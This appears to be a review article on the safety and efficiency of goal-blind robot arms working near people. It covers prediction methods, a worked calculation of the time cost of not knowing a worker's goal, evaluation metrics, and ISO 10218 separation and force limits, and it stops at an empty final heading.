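# Safety and efficiency of robots that do not model human goals

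## What it means for a robot not to model a person's goals

A goal-blind robot uses no estimate of a person's goal when it makes decisions, even if its cameras follow the person's every movement. A person's goal is whatever they are trying to reach or achieve next, such as a part in a bin, a doorway or a finished meal. Robots now work within reach of people at factory benches, in hospitals and in some homes. Some of them estimate a nearby person's goal and plan around it, but many are goal-blind, which can affect the person's safety and the speed of the work.

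For example, a worker and a robot arm might work on opposite sides of a bench with six bins of parts in a row. Each picks parts from these bins to fill a separate tray. The worker's hand leaves the tray and moves toward the middle of the row, where bins 3 and 4 are. The arm's next part is in bin 4.

An overhead depth camera can measure the position of the worker's hand. A few consecutive frames give its speed and direction, and the arm's controller can extend that movement to forecast where the hand will be in half a second. Neither the position nor the forecast shows which bin the worker wants, because a hand reaching for bin 3 moves much like a hand reaching for bin 4 for most of the reach. This matters because the arm can carry on if the worker wants bin 3, but would do better to fetch a different part first if the worker wants bin 4.

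### Sensing, motion prediction and goal modelling

A robot that does not model a person's goals may only sense the person, or it may also predict their motion. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods for forecasting people's paths into three groups. Physics-based methods use equations of motion to project the person's current motion forward. Pattern-based methods learn typical trajectories from recordings of people. Planning-based methods start with the places a person might be heading for and work out how the person would get there. Only planning-based methods need an explicit goal, but pattern-based methods are harder to classify because they may reflect goals indirectly. A network trained on recordings of people walking to doors will probably forecast paths that bend toward doors, even though it may have no representation of a door. A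 physics-based forecast is therefore a better choice for testing a robot that clearly does not model goals.

A robot at a workbench can predict a person's movements well without modelling their goals. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm controller that finds the person's hand with a depth camera and feeds its recent positions to a neural network, which predicts the next few. The controller has no variable for what the person is going to pick up. Its planner keeps an imaginary plane between the arm and the hand's predicted positions, and accepts only plans that end with the arm at rest.

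Predicting a person's next motion is not enough to identify their longer-term goal, because many goals begin with the same steps. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) gives the example of pancakes and muffins, which both start with mixing batter. A kitchen robot that perfectly predicted the next stir could not determine from that prediction whether to fetch the frying pan or the muffin tin.

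A robot can also know a person's goal and still mispredict how they will move. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) recorded people walking to a destination that was in the robot's model. The people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. A simulated quadcopter that remained fully confident in its model, which predicted a direct walk, held its course and passed dangerously close to them.

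### The range of robots

The crudest design does not sense people. At the bins, such an arm goes to bin 4 on schedule, whether or not a hand is already there. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, included this design in an experiment with 80 people because unreactive robots are common in industry. Factories have usually made these robots tolerable by caging them.

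The next step up is a robot that senses the person but treats them as a fixed obstacle. The robot plans around the hand's current position, so its arm may set off for bin 4 just as the hand arrives there. Frequent replanning partly hides this fault, because each new plan starts from an updated position. A robot that assumes constant velocity does somewhat better. It extends the hand's current line of travel, which works well in the middle of a reach but badly when the hand slows to grasp something or turns back. In the experiment by Stratton and colleagues, two people and a mobile robot shared a room 3.5 metres square, and the constant-velocity assumption cut the average error of a 4.8-second forecast from 1.44 to 1.15 metres at one site and from 1.25 to 0.93 metres at the other. The remaining error was still between a quarter and a third of the room's width.

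A robot that uses worst-case prediction doesn't estimate what the person will probably do. It treats every position the person could physically reach as possibly occupied. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used this kind of reasoning to guarantee that an arm comes to a complete stop before a person is within its range. This approach is hard to place in an ordering of robots by how much information they use about the person. It takes account of the worker's position and physical limits but ignores the evidence that the hand is heading for the middle of the row, so in one sense it uses less information about this worker than the constant-velocity robot does, yet it protects them better. However, a hand near the row can get to almost any bin in a moment, which leaves the arm with nowhere to go. Bansal, Bajcsy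 and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, describe such predictions as overly conservative and say they seriously reduce the robot's efficiency. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) makes a similar criticism of existing safety methods, and proposes letting the arm move faster by limiting the energy of any contact instead of ruling contact out.

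All the robots described so far are goal-blind. A goal-inferring robot adds a list of candidate goals, here the six bins, and updates their probabilities as it observes the worker's hand (a later section gives the mathematics). Once the hand turns toward bin 3, the arm can go to bin 4 without waiting for the worker to finish. This saves time compared with the worst-case robot, but it relies on an estimate of the worker's goal that could be wrong.

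A robot that infers a person's goal may pick the wrong one from its list, or the real goal may not be on the list. Bansal and colleagues simulated a ground robot that allowed for two destinations while the person walked straight toward a third, midway between them. The robot's inference gave that path too little probability, and the two collided. The equivalent at the bins would be a worker reaching between bins 3 and 4 for a dropped screw. A robot that infers the wrong goal can therefore be more dangerous than one that infers nothing, so it is treated as a separate case in the range.

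When a person's goal is not on the robot's list, the robot may lose time rather than safety. Fisac and colleagues had people walk to two destinations on the list and then to one that was not on it. A quadcopter that stayed confident in its model kept about the same minimum distance from them as one that lowered its confidence when the model fit badly, but it was several seconds slower. Because an unlisted goal can cause either a collision or a delay, a test that records only one of them may miss the damage.

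Robots also differ in *when* they make use of the person's goal, and much of the experimental work turns on this. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared four robots in an online game in which 196 participants each moved an avatar around a screen, clearing tasks alongside a robot avatar:

- The fixed robot made one plan at the start and changed it only when the plan became impossible, for instance because the person had already done the robot's next task.
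- The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a goal.
- The predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving, on an estimate of where they were heading.
- The oracle robot received the person's true goal as soon as they chose it. No real robot has this, short of the person announcing every move, but it marks the upper limit of what inference could gain.

The game posed no risk of injury, so its closest measure of physical conflict, such as two hands reaching into one bin, is the share of time the person and robot competed for the same task. That share was 18.1% with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive robot, 8.6% with the predictive robot and 1.5% with the oracle. The predictive robot was wrong about the person's goal about 27% of the time, but it still closed more than half of the gap between the fixed robot and the oracle. Such comparisons are used to estimate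 how much performance a robot loses by not knowing what the person wants.

### What counts as safe

*A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) divides safety into physical and psychological safety. Physical safety means that the robot makes no unwanted contact with the person and keeps the forces of any contact the task requires below the thresholds for discomfort and injury. Psychological safety means that the interaction does not harm the person through stress. The survey gives the example of a robot that works with a sharp cutting tool near people and stops whenever someone comes too close. Stopping prevents cuts, but people may still find it very stressful to work next to the robot.

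No robot can eliminate physical risk. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" when someone runs into it. International standards instead define a robot as safe if it operates within limits that reduce the risk to people to an acceptable level. Since its 2025 revision, one such standard, ISO 10218-2, has treated safety around people as a property of the application rather than of the robot alone, so engineers can design and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot. For example, the same arm may be acceptable for a task with a soft gripper but unacceptable with a blade.

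Harmful contact is rare in a well-run experiment, so researchers usually measure something that should precede it. The most common measure is separation distance, which is how far the robot is from the nearest part of a person. Fisac and colleagues measured safety by the smallest horizontal distance between quadcopter and walker on each run. But distance ignores speed, and a hand 20 centimetres from a stationary robot arm is in less danger than one 40 centimetres from an arm swinging toward it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses inverse time-to-collision, which is one divided by the time left before the robot and person would collide, so a higher number means a collision would happen sooner.

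Some measures are looser proxies for safety. In a tower-building study, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) treats shorter robot trajectories as a sign of safety because the arm had to replan along a longer path whenever it interfered with the person. That may hold for this task, but in general an arm could equally take a long path to keep well clear of the person, and a robot that did so would look less safe by this measure.

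How safe a person feels has to be measured separately, usually with a questionnaire, and may be more than one quantity. In the 2026 virtual-reality study that used time-to-collision, participants' ratings of perceived safety were only moderately correlated (0.41) with their sense of control over the situation.

### What counts as efficient

Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot can satisfy the safety standards trivially by staying switched off. A safety result is therefore of little use without a measure of how much work the robot did. Lopez and colleagues note that a collision also interrupts the work of both the robot and the person, so safety and efficiency do not always conflict. But a robot that stops every time a person's hand moves will score well on distance from the person and get little work done.

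Efficiency also depends on whose task is being measured. The robot's efficiency is how fast it completes its own task, which is all that a measure such as the quadcopter's travel time captures. The person's efficiency is how fast they complete theirs, including any waiting and detours the robot causes. Team efficiency covers both, and the way a study combines them can determine its result. Stratton and colleagues counted the goals that the human and the robot each reached per second and averaged the two rates to get the team's score. An average like this can rise while the person slows down, as long as the robot speeds up by more. At the bins, an arm that always takes the part it needs and makes the worker wait could therefore score well. Measuring the time to finish the whole job, such as filling both trays, would make this less likely.

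Researchers sometimes add fluency as an aim, separate from task efficiency. *Evaluating Fluency* (Hoffman, 2019) defines it as the coordinated meshing of joint activities in a well-synchronized team. Two teams might fill their trays in the same time, one taking turns smoothly and the other making repeated false starts.

### The connection to AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people actually want. Its central concern is that a machine can do its assigned task well and still obstruct or harm a person whose aims it does not represent. A robot that does not model a person's goals is a small, physical example of this problem.

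In an experiment by Stratton and colleagues, two people built towers of blocks while a robot travelled between their workstations. The robot's controller chose movements by penalising distance from its next station, intrusion on people's personal space, and leaving the workspace. Nothing in this calculation represented the towers. One version of the robot did not sense people, so it also lacked the information needed to respect their space. That version reached more stations per second than any of the other four, and it scored higher than the two most elaborate predictors on the team average. People reported more discomfort around it than around one of those two, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians.

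Across all the versions, people walked faster when the robot took longer paths. At one of the two sites, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and reported more discomfort when its motion was fast and direct. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, but they fit the worry that the robot gained part of its efficiency by making the people around it less efficient and less comfortable.

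In the same data, people walked most smoothly around the blind robot, and some participants commented that it "seemed more predictable". A robot that never adjusts to anyone is at least easy to anticipate. How far this advantage carries over to other settings depends a good deal on speed. This robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, slow enough for people to step around it, but a worker with a hand in bin 4 would have much less time to avoid a fast arm.

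## How to define and calculate the cost of missing a goal

The cost of missing the goal is the best time a goal-blind robot can achieve at a given level of risk, minus the best time of a robot that knows the person's goal and runs the same risk. If T(r) stands for the shortest average time a robot can manage while keeping its risk at or below r, then:

cost(r) = T(r) for the goal-blind robot − T(r) for the oracle robot

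Risk can be any agreed measure of harm or near-harm, such as the share of trips on which the robot comes within 20 centimetres of a person's hand. The two robots must otherwise be identical, including their arms, speed limits and safety rules, or the difference will include more than the value of knowing the goal.

The goal-blind robot used for comparison also has to perform well. In the online game that Liu and colleagues ran, the reactive robot finished sooner than the fixed robot without estimating where anyone was heading. Comparing the predictive robot only with the fixed robot would therefore overstate how much time goal inference saves, because ordinary replanning accounts for some of the savings.

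Decision theorists call the general version of this quantity the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as the expected improvement in a plan if the planner could know uncertain outcomes in advance, and treats it as an upper limit on the value of learning those outcomes. The same limit applies to robots. If an oracle that knows the human's goal saves 0.9 seconds per trip, a goal-inference system that delays every trip by a second will lose more time than it saves.

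*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subtraction for robots that people control through brain signals. It subtracts an oracle's distance from the person's target from the robot's distance at each step, then sums these differences over all steps to get the robot's "regret". The calculation has no penalty for coming close to anyone, so it doesn't hold risk fixed.

Comparisons need to hold risk fixed because a robot can often save time by taking more risk. A goal-blind arm that cuts across the bench whatever the worker is doing may be nearly as fast as a careful arm that knows the worker's goal. Comparing only their times would then make knowing the goal seem to be of little value. Comparing a very cautious goal-blind robot with a riskier goal-inferring one makes the opposite mistake, because it attributes to goal inference the time saved by taking more risk.

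### A worked example with two paths

Suppose a robot arm can carry a part along a short path in 4 seconds or a long path in 6, and must choose before a worker moves. On 30% of trips, the worker reaches across the short path. If the arm has taken that path, it has to stop and back off, which adds 5 seconds and counts as a close approach.

An arm that always takes the short path needs 4 seconds on 70% of trips and 9 seconds on the rest. It averages 5.5 seconds, with a risk of 0.3. An arm that always takes the long path needs 6 seconds and has no risk. The oracle takes the long path only when the worker is going to reach across, so it averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 seconds, also with no risk.

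If the test allows no close approaches, the goal-blind arm must always take the long path, and the cost of missing the goal is 6 − 4.6 = 1.4 seconds. If a risk of 0.3 is acceptable, the arm can always take the short path, and the cost falls to 0.9 seconds. Allowing this risk doesn't change the oracle's time, because meeting the worker on the short path takes 9 seconds and going round takes 6.

For risk limits between 0 and 0.3, the goal-blind arm can choose its path at random. If it takes the short path on a share p of trips, its average time is 6 − 0.5p seconds and its risk is 0.3p. It can therefore reach every point on the line between "always short" and "always long" without modeling the worker's goal. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove the equivalent result for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. Using a weighted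 coin to choose between two classifiers can give any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs.

### Adding a guess

Now suppose the arm guesses whether the worker will reach across, and the guess is right with probability q whatever the worker does. It takes the long path when it expects a reach and the short path otherwise. There are four possible outcomes:

- The worker reaches across and the arm expected it (probability 0.3q): 6 seconds.
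- The worker reaches across and the arm did not expect it (0.3(1 − q)): 9 seconds and a close approach.
- The short path stays clear and the arm expected that (0.7q): 4 seconds.
- The short path stays clear but the arm expected a reach (0.7(1 − q)): 6 seconds.

The average time is 6.9 − 2.3q seconds, and the risk is 0.3(1 − q). At q = 0.8, the average time is 5.06 seconds and the risk is 0.06. The last column of this table gives the time of a random mix of the two paths that has the same risk.

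| Robot | Average time (s) | Risk | Random mix at same risk (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 5.50 | 0.30 | 5.50 |
| Always long | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Guess, right 50% of the time | 5.75 | 0.15 | 5.75 |
| Guess, right 80% of the time | 5.06 | 0.06 | 5.90 |
| Oracle | 4.60 | 0 | 6.00 |

The arm that guesses the goal is faster on average than "always short" only when q is above 0.61. But this comparison ignores risk. At q = 0.61, the guessing arm has a close approach on about 12% of trips, compared with 30% for "always short". A fair comparison would use a goal-blind arm with the same risk as the guessing arm. That goal-blind arm takes the short path on a share 1 − q of trips, chosen at random, and averages 5.5 + 0.5q seconds. The guessing arm is faster than this for any q above 0.5.

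At equal risk both arms meet the worker equally often, so the 5-second delays cancel out. The arms then differ only in how often they use the short path when it is clear. The guessing arm takes it on a share q of those trips, and the random mix on a share 1 − q. Each extra use saves 2 seconds, and the path is clear on 70% of trips, so guessing saves 0.7 × 2 × (2q − 1) seconds on average. At q = 0.8 the saving is 0.84 seconds, about 65% of the 1.3 seconds an oracle would save at the same risk.

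A guess may be better at recognising one goal than the other. If it is right with probability a when the worker reaches across and b when they don't, the saving becomes 1.4 × (a + b − 1) seconds. The guess therefore saves time if a + b is above 1, which means the arm expects a reach more often when one is coming than when it isn't. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this condition is met. An arm that never expects a reach is right 70% of the time, but it behaves exactly like the "always short" arm and so saves no time. Provost and Fawcett give a more extreme case, in which one class is 999 times as common as the other and a rule that always picks the common class is 99.9% accurate.

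A guess that beats a coin flip is not always worth using. If a risk of 0.3 is acceptable and only time matters, a guess with q = 0.55 is a poor choice because it takes 5.64 seconds, while "always short" takes 5.5 seconds.

### Assumptions behind the result

The random mix is a fair comparison only if the risk limit applies to the average over many trips. A safety engineer may reasonably refuse to let a random choice decide whether an arm endangers someone. Without mixing, the goal-blind arm must take the long path under any limit below 0.3, and the cost stays at 1.4 seconds throughout that range. The guess also looks worse if the limit applies to each trip. At q = 0.8, its risk averages 0.06 over all trips, but the chance of a close approach is almost 10% on the 62% of trips where the arm takes the short path.

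The limit must also apply to both robots in the same way. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of planning under a limit on the probability of failure in which perfect information seems to have negative value. Something similar can happen with the two paths. If meeting the worker delayed the arm by only half a second, "always short" would average 4.15 seconds. An oracle that had to avoid every close approach would still average 4.6 seconds, so knowing the goal would appear to add 0.45 seconds. But the goal-blind arm would be using a risk allowance that the oracle didn't have. With the same allowance, the oracle would also take the short path every time, and the cost of missing the goal would be zero.

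The calculation also assumes that the worker behaves the same way whether or not the arm is guessing. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* points out that acquiring information publicly can change the probabilities a decision rests on, even enough to give the information negative value. A worker who notices that the arm always gives way might start reaching across more often. If the share of trips with a reach rose from 30% to 75%, even the oracle would average 5.5 seconds, the same as "always short" averaged before the worker's habits changed.

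The guess must also come early enough, because any time the arm spends waiting to watch the worker's hand is subtracted from the saving. At q = 0.8, a wait of more than 0.84 seconds would eliminate the saving.

The example allows one guess per trip, but many robots keep guessing as they move. The pattern of their errors then matters as much as the number. Kim and colleagues prove that total regret stays bounded if each goal produces a different pattern of guesses. If two goals produce the same pattern, the robot can never learn to tell them apart and its regret keeps growing. The proof assumes that the person's goal is fixed, that successive guesses are independent, and that the robot always acts on its most probable goal. In a simulated task with four goals, regret ranged from 22.7 to 162.6 across five sets of guesses that were all 50% accurate.

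They also report two decoders of real brain signals that were equally accurate in validation (20 of 57 trials each) but differed 9.6-fold in regret on new data. The decoders' accuracies on the new data also differed (48.3% and 34.7%), so the simulation, in which accuracy was equal, is better evidence.

### What common measures miss

How much knowing the goal seems to help can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. *HEIR* (2026), a study of robots that infer what a person wants from their viewpoint and gaze, tested a planner given the person's true intent, a predicted intent, or no intent. The planner scored 65, 56 and 40 respectively on a planning measure called Core, so prediction closed 64% of the gap between no intent and true intent. On task completion, it scored 42.79, 42.73 and 39.85, so prediction closed almost all of the gap. Neither score measures time or risk, so neither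 gives the cost as defined above.

**Completion time** is the most direct measure of efficiency, but it depends on when the clock runs. Liu and colleagues paused the clock whenever a participant was choosing the next task, so if a robot's behaviour made people hesitate over that choice, the delay didn't count. It also depends on which trials are averaged. *SONG* (2026), a simulator for robots moving among people, averages completion time over successful trials only. If a robot crosses a room in 10 seconds on 80 trials and freezes until a 60-second limit on the other 20, its average is 10 seconds over successful trials but 20 seconds over all trials. *SONG* also reports success and time-out rates, which would reveal the freezes.

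*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) also restricts its social measures to successful trials, on the grounds that collisions and time-outs are already reported elsewhere and would dominate the results. This is reasonable for comfort, but the social measures include minimum distance, so the distance results leave out the robot's worst approaches, those in which it hit someone.

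A fast robot may be skipping some of its work. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compared two controllers on the same pick-and-place route in 15,000-second simulations. The first completed 994 laps but reached 62.91% of its waypoints and strayed into the operator's workspace. The second completed 789 laps and reached 92.91%. Multiplying laps by the share of waypoints reached gives about 625 laps' worth of work for the first controller and 733 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite completing fewer laps.

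**Idle time** is the share of a task during which the person or the robot is doing nothing, but it doesn't show why. In an assembly experiment, *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that the robot was idle 30.83% of the time, which included all the time it spent on perception as well as waiting for the person. Better goal inference might shorten the waiting, but a faster camera could also lower this figure. A narrower measure is functional delay, which *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) defines as the time between the person withdrawing their hand and the robot starting to reach.

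**Concurrent motion**, the share of time when the human and the robot are both active, seems to show good teamwork, but it also depends on how fast each moves. A robot arm that carries a part at half speed moves for twice as long, which can raise concurrent motion without finishing the task sooner. *Grip-that-there* (2021) found more concurrent activity in the task that needed closer coordination, and suggested that the robot's slowness had left fewer chances to work simultaneously in the other.

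It isn't clear that either measure tracks how smooth the teamwork feels. In simulated interactions, *Evaluating Fluency* linked viewers' ratings to human idle time and functional delay, but not to robot idle time or concurrent activity. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with videos of a real robot and found that these measures had little effect on most ratings. Its strongest result was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when concurrent activity was higher, but the time when both human and robot were idle also fell in those videos. Both studies used ratings from people who watched the work rather than took part in it.

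**The number of stops** usually means protective stops, in which the robot halts automatically because a person is too close for its current speed. Total time lost to stops and slowdowns is a better measure, because a count gives a half-second pause the same weight as a 30-second halt and leaves out slowdowns. The count also depends on the safety settings. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) timed one task under several regimes. In one, the arm stopped when a person came within 1.17 metres. In another, it slowed at 1.33 metres and stopped only at 0.60, and this regime outperformed most of the others. A count of zero is ambiguous, because a robot that can't sense people never stops for them.

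**Separation distance** can be an average or a minimum. *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020) averages the closest distance between person and robot over every frame of a trial. If an arm spends 59 seconds a metre from someone and one second 5 centimetres away, that average is 98 centimetres. The minimum would be 5 centimetres, but it depends on a single frame, so one tracking error can determine it. Longer trials also tend to have lower minimums because there is more time for a close approach. *Coordinating human-robot collaboration by EEG-based human intention prediction and vigilance control* reports a low percentile of the minimum distances as well as their mean, which shows how near the robot and person came in the closer trials.

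More distance isn't always safer, either. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) scored a planner designed to move considerately around people at 0.73 on a safety index, below the 0.82 of a planner that treated people as obstacles. The considerate planner passed close to people without entering their intimate space, which lowered its score. Studies may also define collisions differently. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) counts a collision whenever the distance falls below a threshold, while *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports collisions separately from breaches of a safety limit, which don't necessarily lead to a collision.

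**Contact force** indicates injury more directly than distance does, but it can be measured only when there is contact, so a robot that narrowly misses someone's face ten times registers no force. A single force figure also omits where the contact happened. One regime in *Safe physical HRI* stopped the arm only when the person's head came near and otherwise slowed it, because the reduced speed was acceptable only if the head was protected. A useful record would include the body part and the shape of whatever touched it.

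**Perceived safety** varies with a person's role and experience as well as with the robot. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, had 61 people either watch a rescue robot or be carried by it. Repeated exposure made the people being carried feel less safe, so a robot tested second could score worse for that reason alone. The answers to one question ranged from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe", so a higher average was not necessarily better. People also can't report a danger they didn't notice.

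Some numerical measures do follow people's opinions. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to rate animations of 24 real robot runs. Average minimum distance, time spent in people's intimate space and time to goal were among the measures that correlated best with the ratings. Grouping the runs by all eleven measures matched the grouping by ratings no better than chance. Grouping them by the best subset of five measures matched fairly well (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that subset was the best of 2,047 combinations tried on only 24 runs, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

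### Plotting safety against efficiency

A graph with risk on the horizontal axis and average time on the vertical axis shows the cost of missing the goal. Each version of a robot is one point, and points nearer the bottom left are better. In the two-path example, "always long" is at (0, 6) and "always short" is at (0.3, 5.5). The line joining them shows what a goal-blind arm can achieve. The oracle's line is flat at 4.6 seconds. The cost at any risk is the vertical gap between the two lines. The guess with q = 0.8, at (0.06, 5.06), lies between them.

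Real robots have more than two settings. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) tested 54 values of one parameter in a humanoid's safety controller and kept those that no other value could beat on both safety and performance. These values form a Pareto front. The front differed a lot between the eight tasks, so a setting tuned on one task may be a poor choice for another. Designers should therefore vary the settings of the goal-blind and goal-inferring robots separately on each task, and compare the resulting fronts instead of single points.

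A test with only one or two settings per robot can show that a trade-off exists, but not which robot is better. In a simulated scenario in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026), a planner with a stricter safety condition took 39.85 seconds and one with a looser condition took 31.17, while a more short-sighted method succeeded in only one run out of five. To include people's reactions as well, a study could start from the extremes. Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benefits of Multi-Objective Trajectory Adaptation in Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, where 18 people worked with a robot that took the shortest path, one that kept as far away as possible, and one that balanced several aims.

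Each point also needs error bars, especially for risk. A robot with a true risk of 0.06 has a 29% chance of completing 20 trials without a close approach, and would then look as safe as the oracle. If no close approaches occur in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is still 0.14. A small study is often enough to compare times fairly well, but usually not to confirm that the risks were equal.

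### Separating the robot, the person and the team

The vertical axis should have separate versions for the robot's time, the person's time and the team's time, because a team average can hide what the person loses. If each close approach in the two-path example also makes the worker wait 3 seconds, always taking the short path instead of the long one saves the arm 0.5 seconds per trip but loses the worker 0.9 seconds.

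Idle times can mislead in the same way. *Prediction-Based Human-Robot Collaboration in Assembly Tasks Using a Learning from Demonstration Model* found that its robot was idle for much less time than the person, and took this as a sign that the robot was being used effectively. But if the worker costs more per hour than the robot, the employer could be better off with the robot waiting instead. Conversely, *SocNavBench* (2021) accepts that a less efficient path may be fine if the robot yields to pedestrians more often.

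Measuring the person's efficiency takes some planning, because a robot's logs don't contain it. *Crowd against the machine* (2021) compares the speed of people within a metre of the robot with that of the whole crowd, so it can detect a robot that slows down the people near it. At a workbench, the equivalent would be to compare the worker's time on the same task with the arm running and with it switched off.

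The team's time isn't always a sum or an average of the arm's and the worker's times. For example, the job may end only when both have finished, and the worker may need 10 seconds whichever path the arm takes. An arm that always takes the long path still finishes within those 10 seconds, so it doesn't delay the job. The cost of missing the goal with no risk allowed is then 1.4 seconds for the arm and zero for the team.

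## Keeping people safe without knowing their goals

A robot arm can avoid hitting a person's hand without inferring what the person is reaching for. Given the hand's distance, the maximum speed of a hand and the arm's stopping time, its controller can halt the arm in time whatever the person does next. Industrial safety rules work this way, as do several research methods with mathematical guarantees. Robots with and without goal inference have to be compared at the level of risk that these rules and methods set. The rules and methods also account for much of the time lost by robots without goal inference.

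### Speed and separation monitoring

Under speed and separation monitoring, a person may share a space with a moving robot as long as the separation distance stays above a calculated minimum, the protective distance. If the person comes closer, the robot makes a protective stop. The protective distance has to be long enough for the robot to come to rest before the person can reach it:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

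- v_h is the person's assumed speed toward the robot.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the person's movement to the moment the robot starts braking. It includes delays in the sensor and the computer.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is at rest.
- v_r is the robot's speed toward the person.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it.
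- Z is an allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, and C and Z add up to 0.2 metres. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. At 0.25 metres per second, it needs 0.1 seconds and about 0.01 metres.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
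|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot is at rest | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | about 0.56 m |

Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed roughly halves the distance. Most of the reduction comes from the first row, because a robot that stops sooner gives the person less time to move closer. The slower speed is also the upper limit for "reduced speed" in the current industrial standard, 250 millimetres per second (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

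These distances are large for a workbench. If the row of six bins from the earlier example is 1.2 metres long, a hand in the middle is 0.6 metres from either end. An arm working over the row could never run at 1 metre per second while the hand was there, and could reach 0.25 metres per second only at the very ends. Whether the worker chooses bin 3 or bin 4 makes no difference, because the formula treats the hand as already heading for the arm.

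A controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed that the current distance allows. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* does this for its baseline arm, which reacts in 0.15 seconds, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and has a margin of 0.25 metres. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the arm can move at up to 1 metre per second when they are 1.48 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when they are 0.94 metres away. It has to stand still when they are closer than 0.49 metres.

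Simpler installations replace the continuous calculation with two fixed fields on the floor. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a horizontal laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm runs at full speed when both are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. As a person crosses the warning field toward the arm, its speed decreases linearly, so it runs at half speed when they are halfway across.

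### Limits on contact force and pressure

Some tasks bring the robot too close to people to keep a useful protective distance. The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can strike or squeeze someone.

The limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part, such as a hand pinned against the bench, and may keep pressing. In a transient contact, the robot strikes a hand that is free to recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, covering both kinds of contact. Pressure needs its own limit because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces 10 newtons per square centimetre, but on a 1-square-centimetre edge it produces 100.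 A designer can therefore reduce pressure without slowing the arm by rounding its edges, enlarging the contact area or adding soft surfaces.

The rules for people and robots sharing a space used to be split between two documents. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots, named four ways to share a space but didn't explain how to carry them out. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied those details in 2016. The 2025 edition of the standard incorporated "most of the requirements" of that specification (ISO, 2025). Hartmann and colleagues say the standard fully absorbed the specification, which goes further than ISO's wording.

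Of the parts carried over, the annex on separation distance is normative, meaning that anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow it, while the annexes that list the contact limits and explain how to measure contact are informative, meaning that they are guidance. The main text still requires whoever installs the robot to assess possible contacts and measure the forces and pressures involved, so a data sheet for the arm alone is not enough. The instruction handbook must also give the stopping distances for separation monitoring, and the effective masses and contact areas for force limiting. A test designer could take several of the values in the formula above from the handbook.

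A companion standard, ISO 10218-1, covers the robot itself. Its 2025 edition divides robots into two classes and, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, specifies a maximum-force test for Class I. IBF Solutions, a firm that writes about machine safety, describes Class I robots as very weak and posing no significant hazard, and expects most industrial robots to fall into the other class.

### Worst-case prediction

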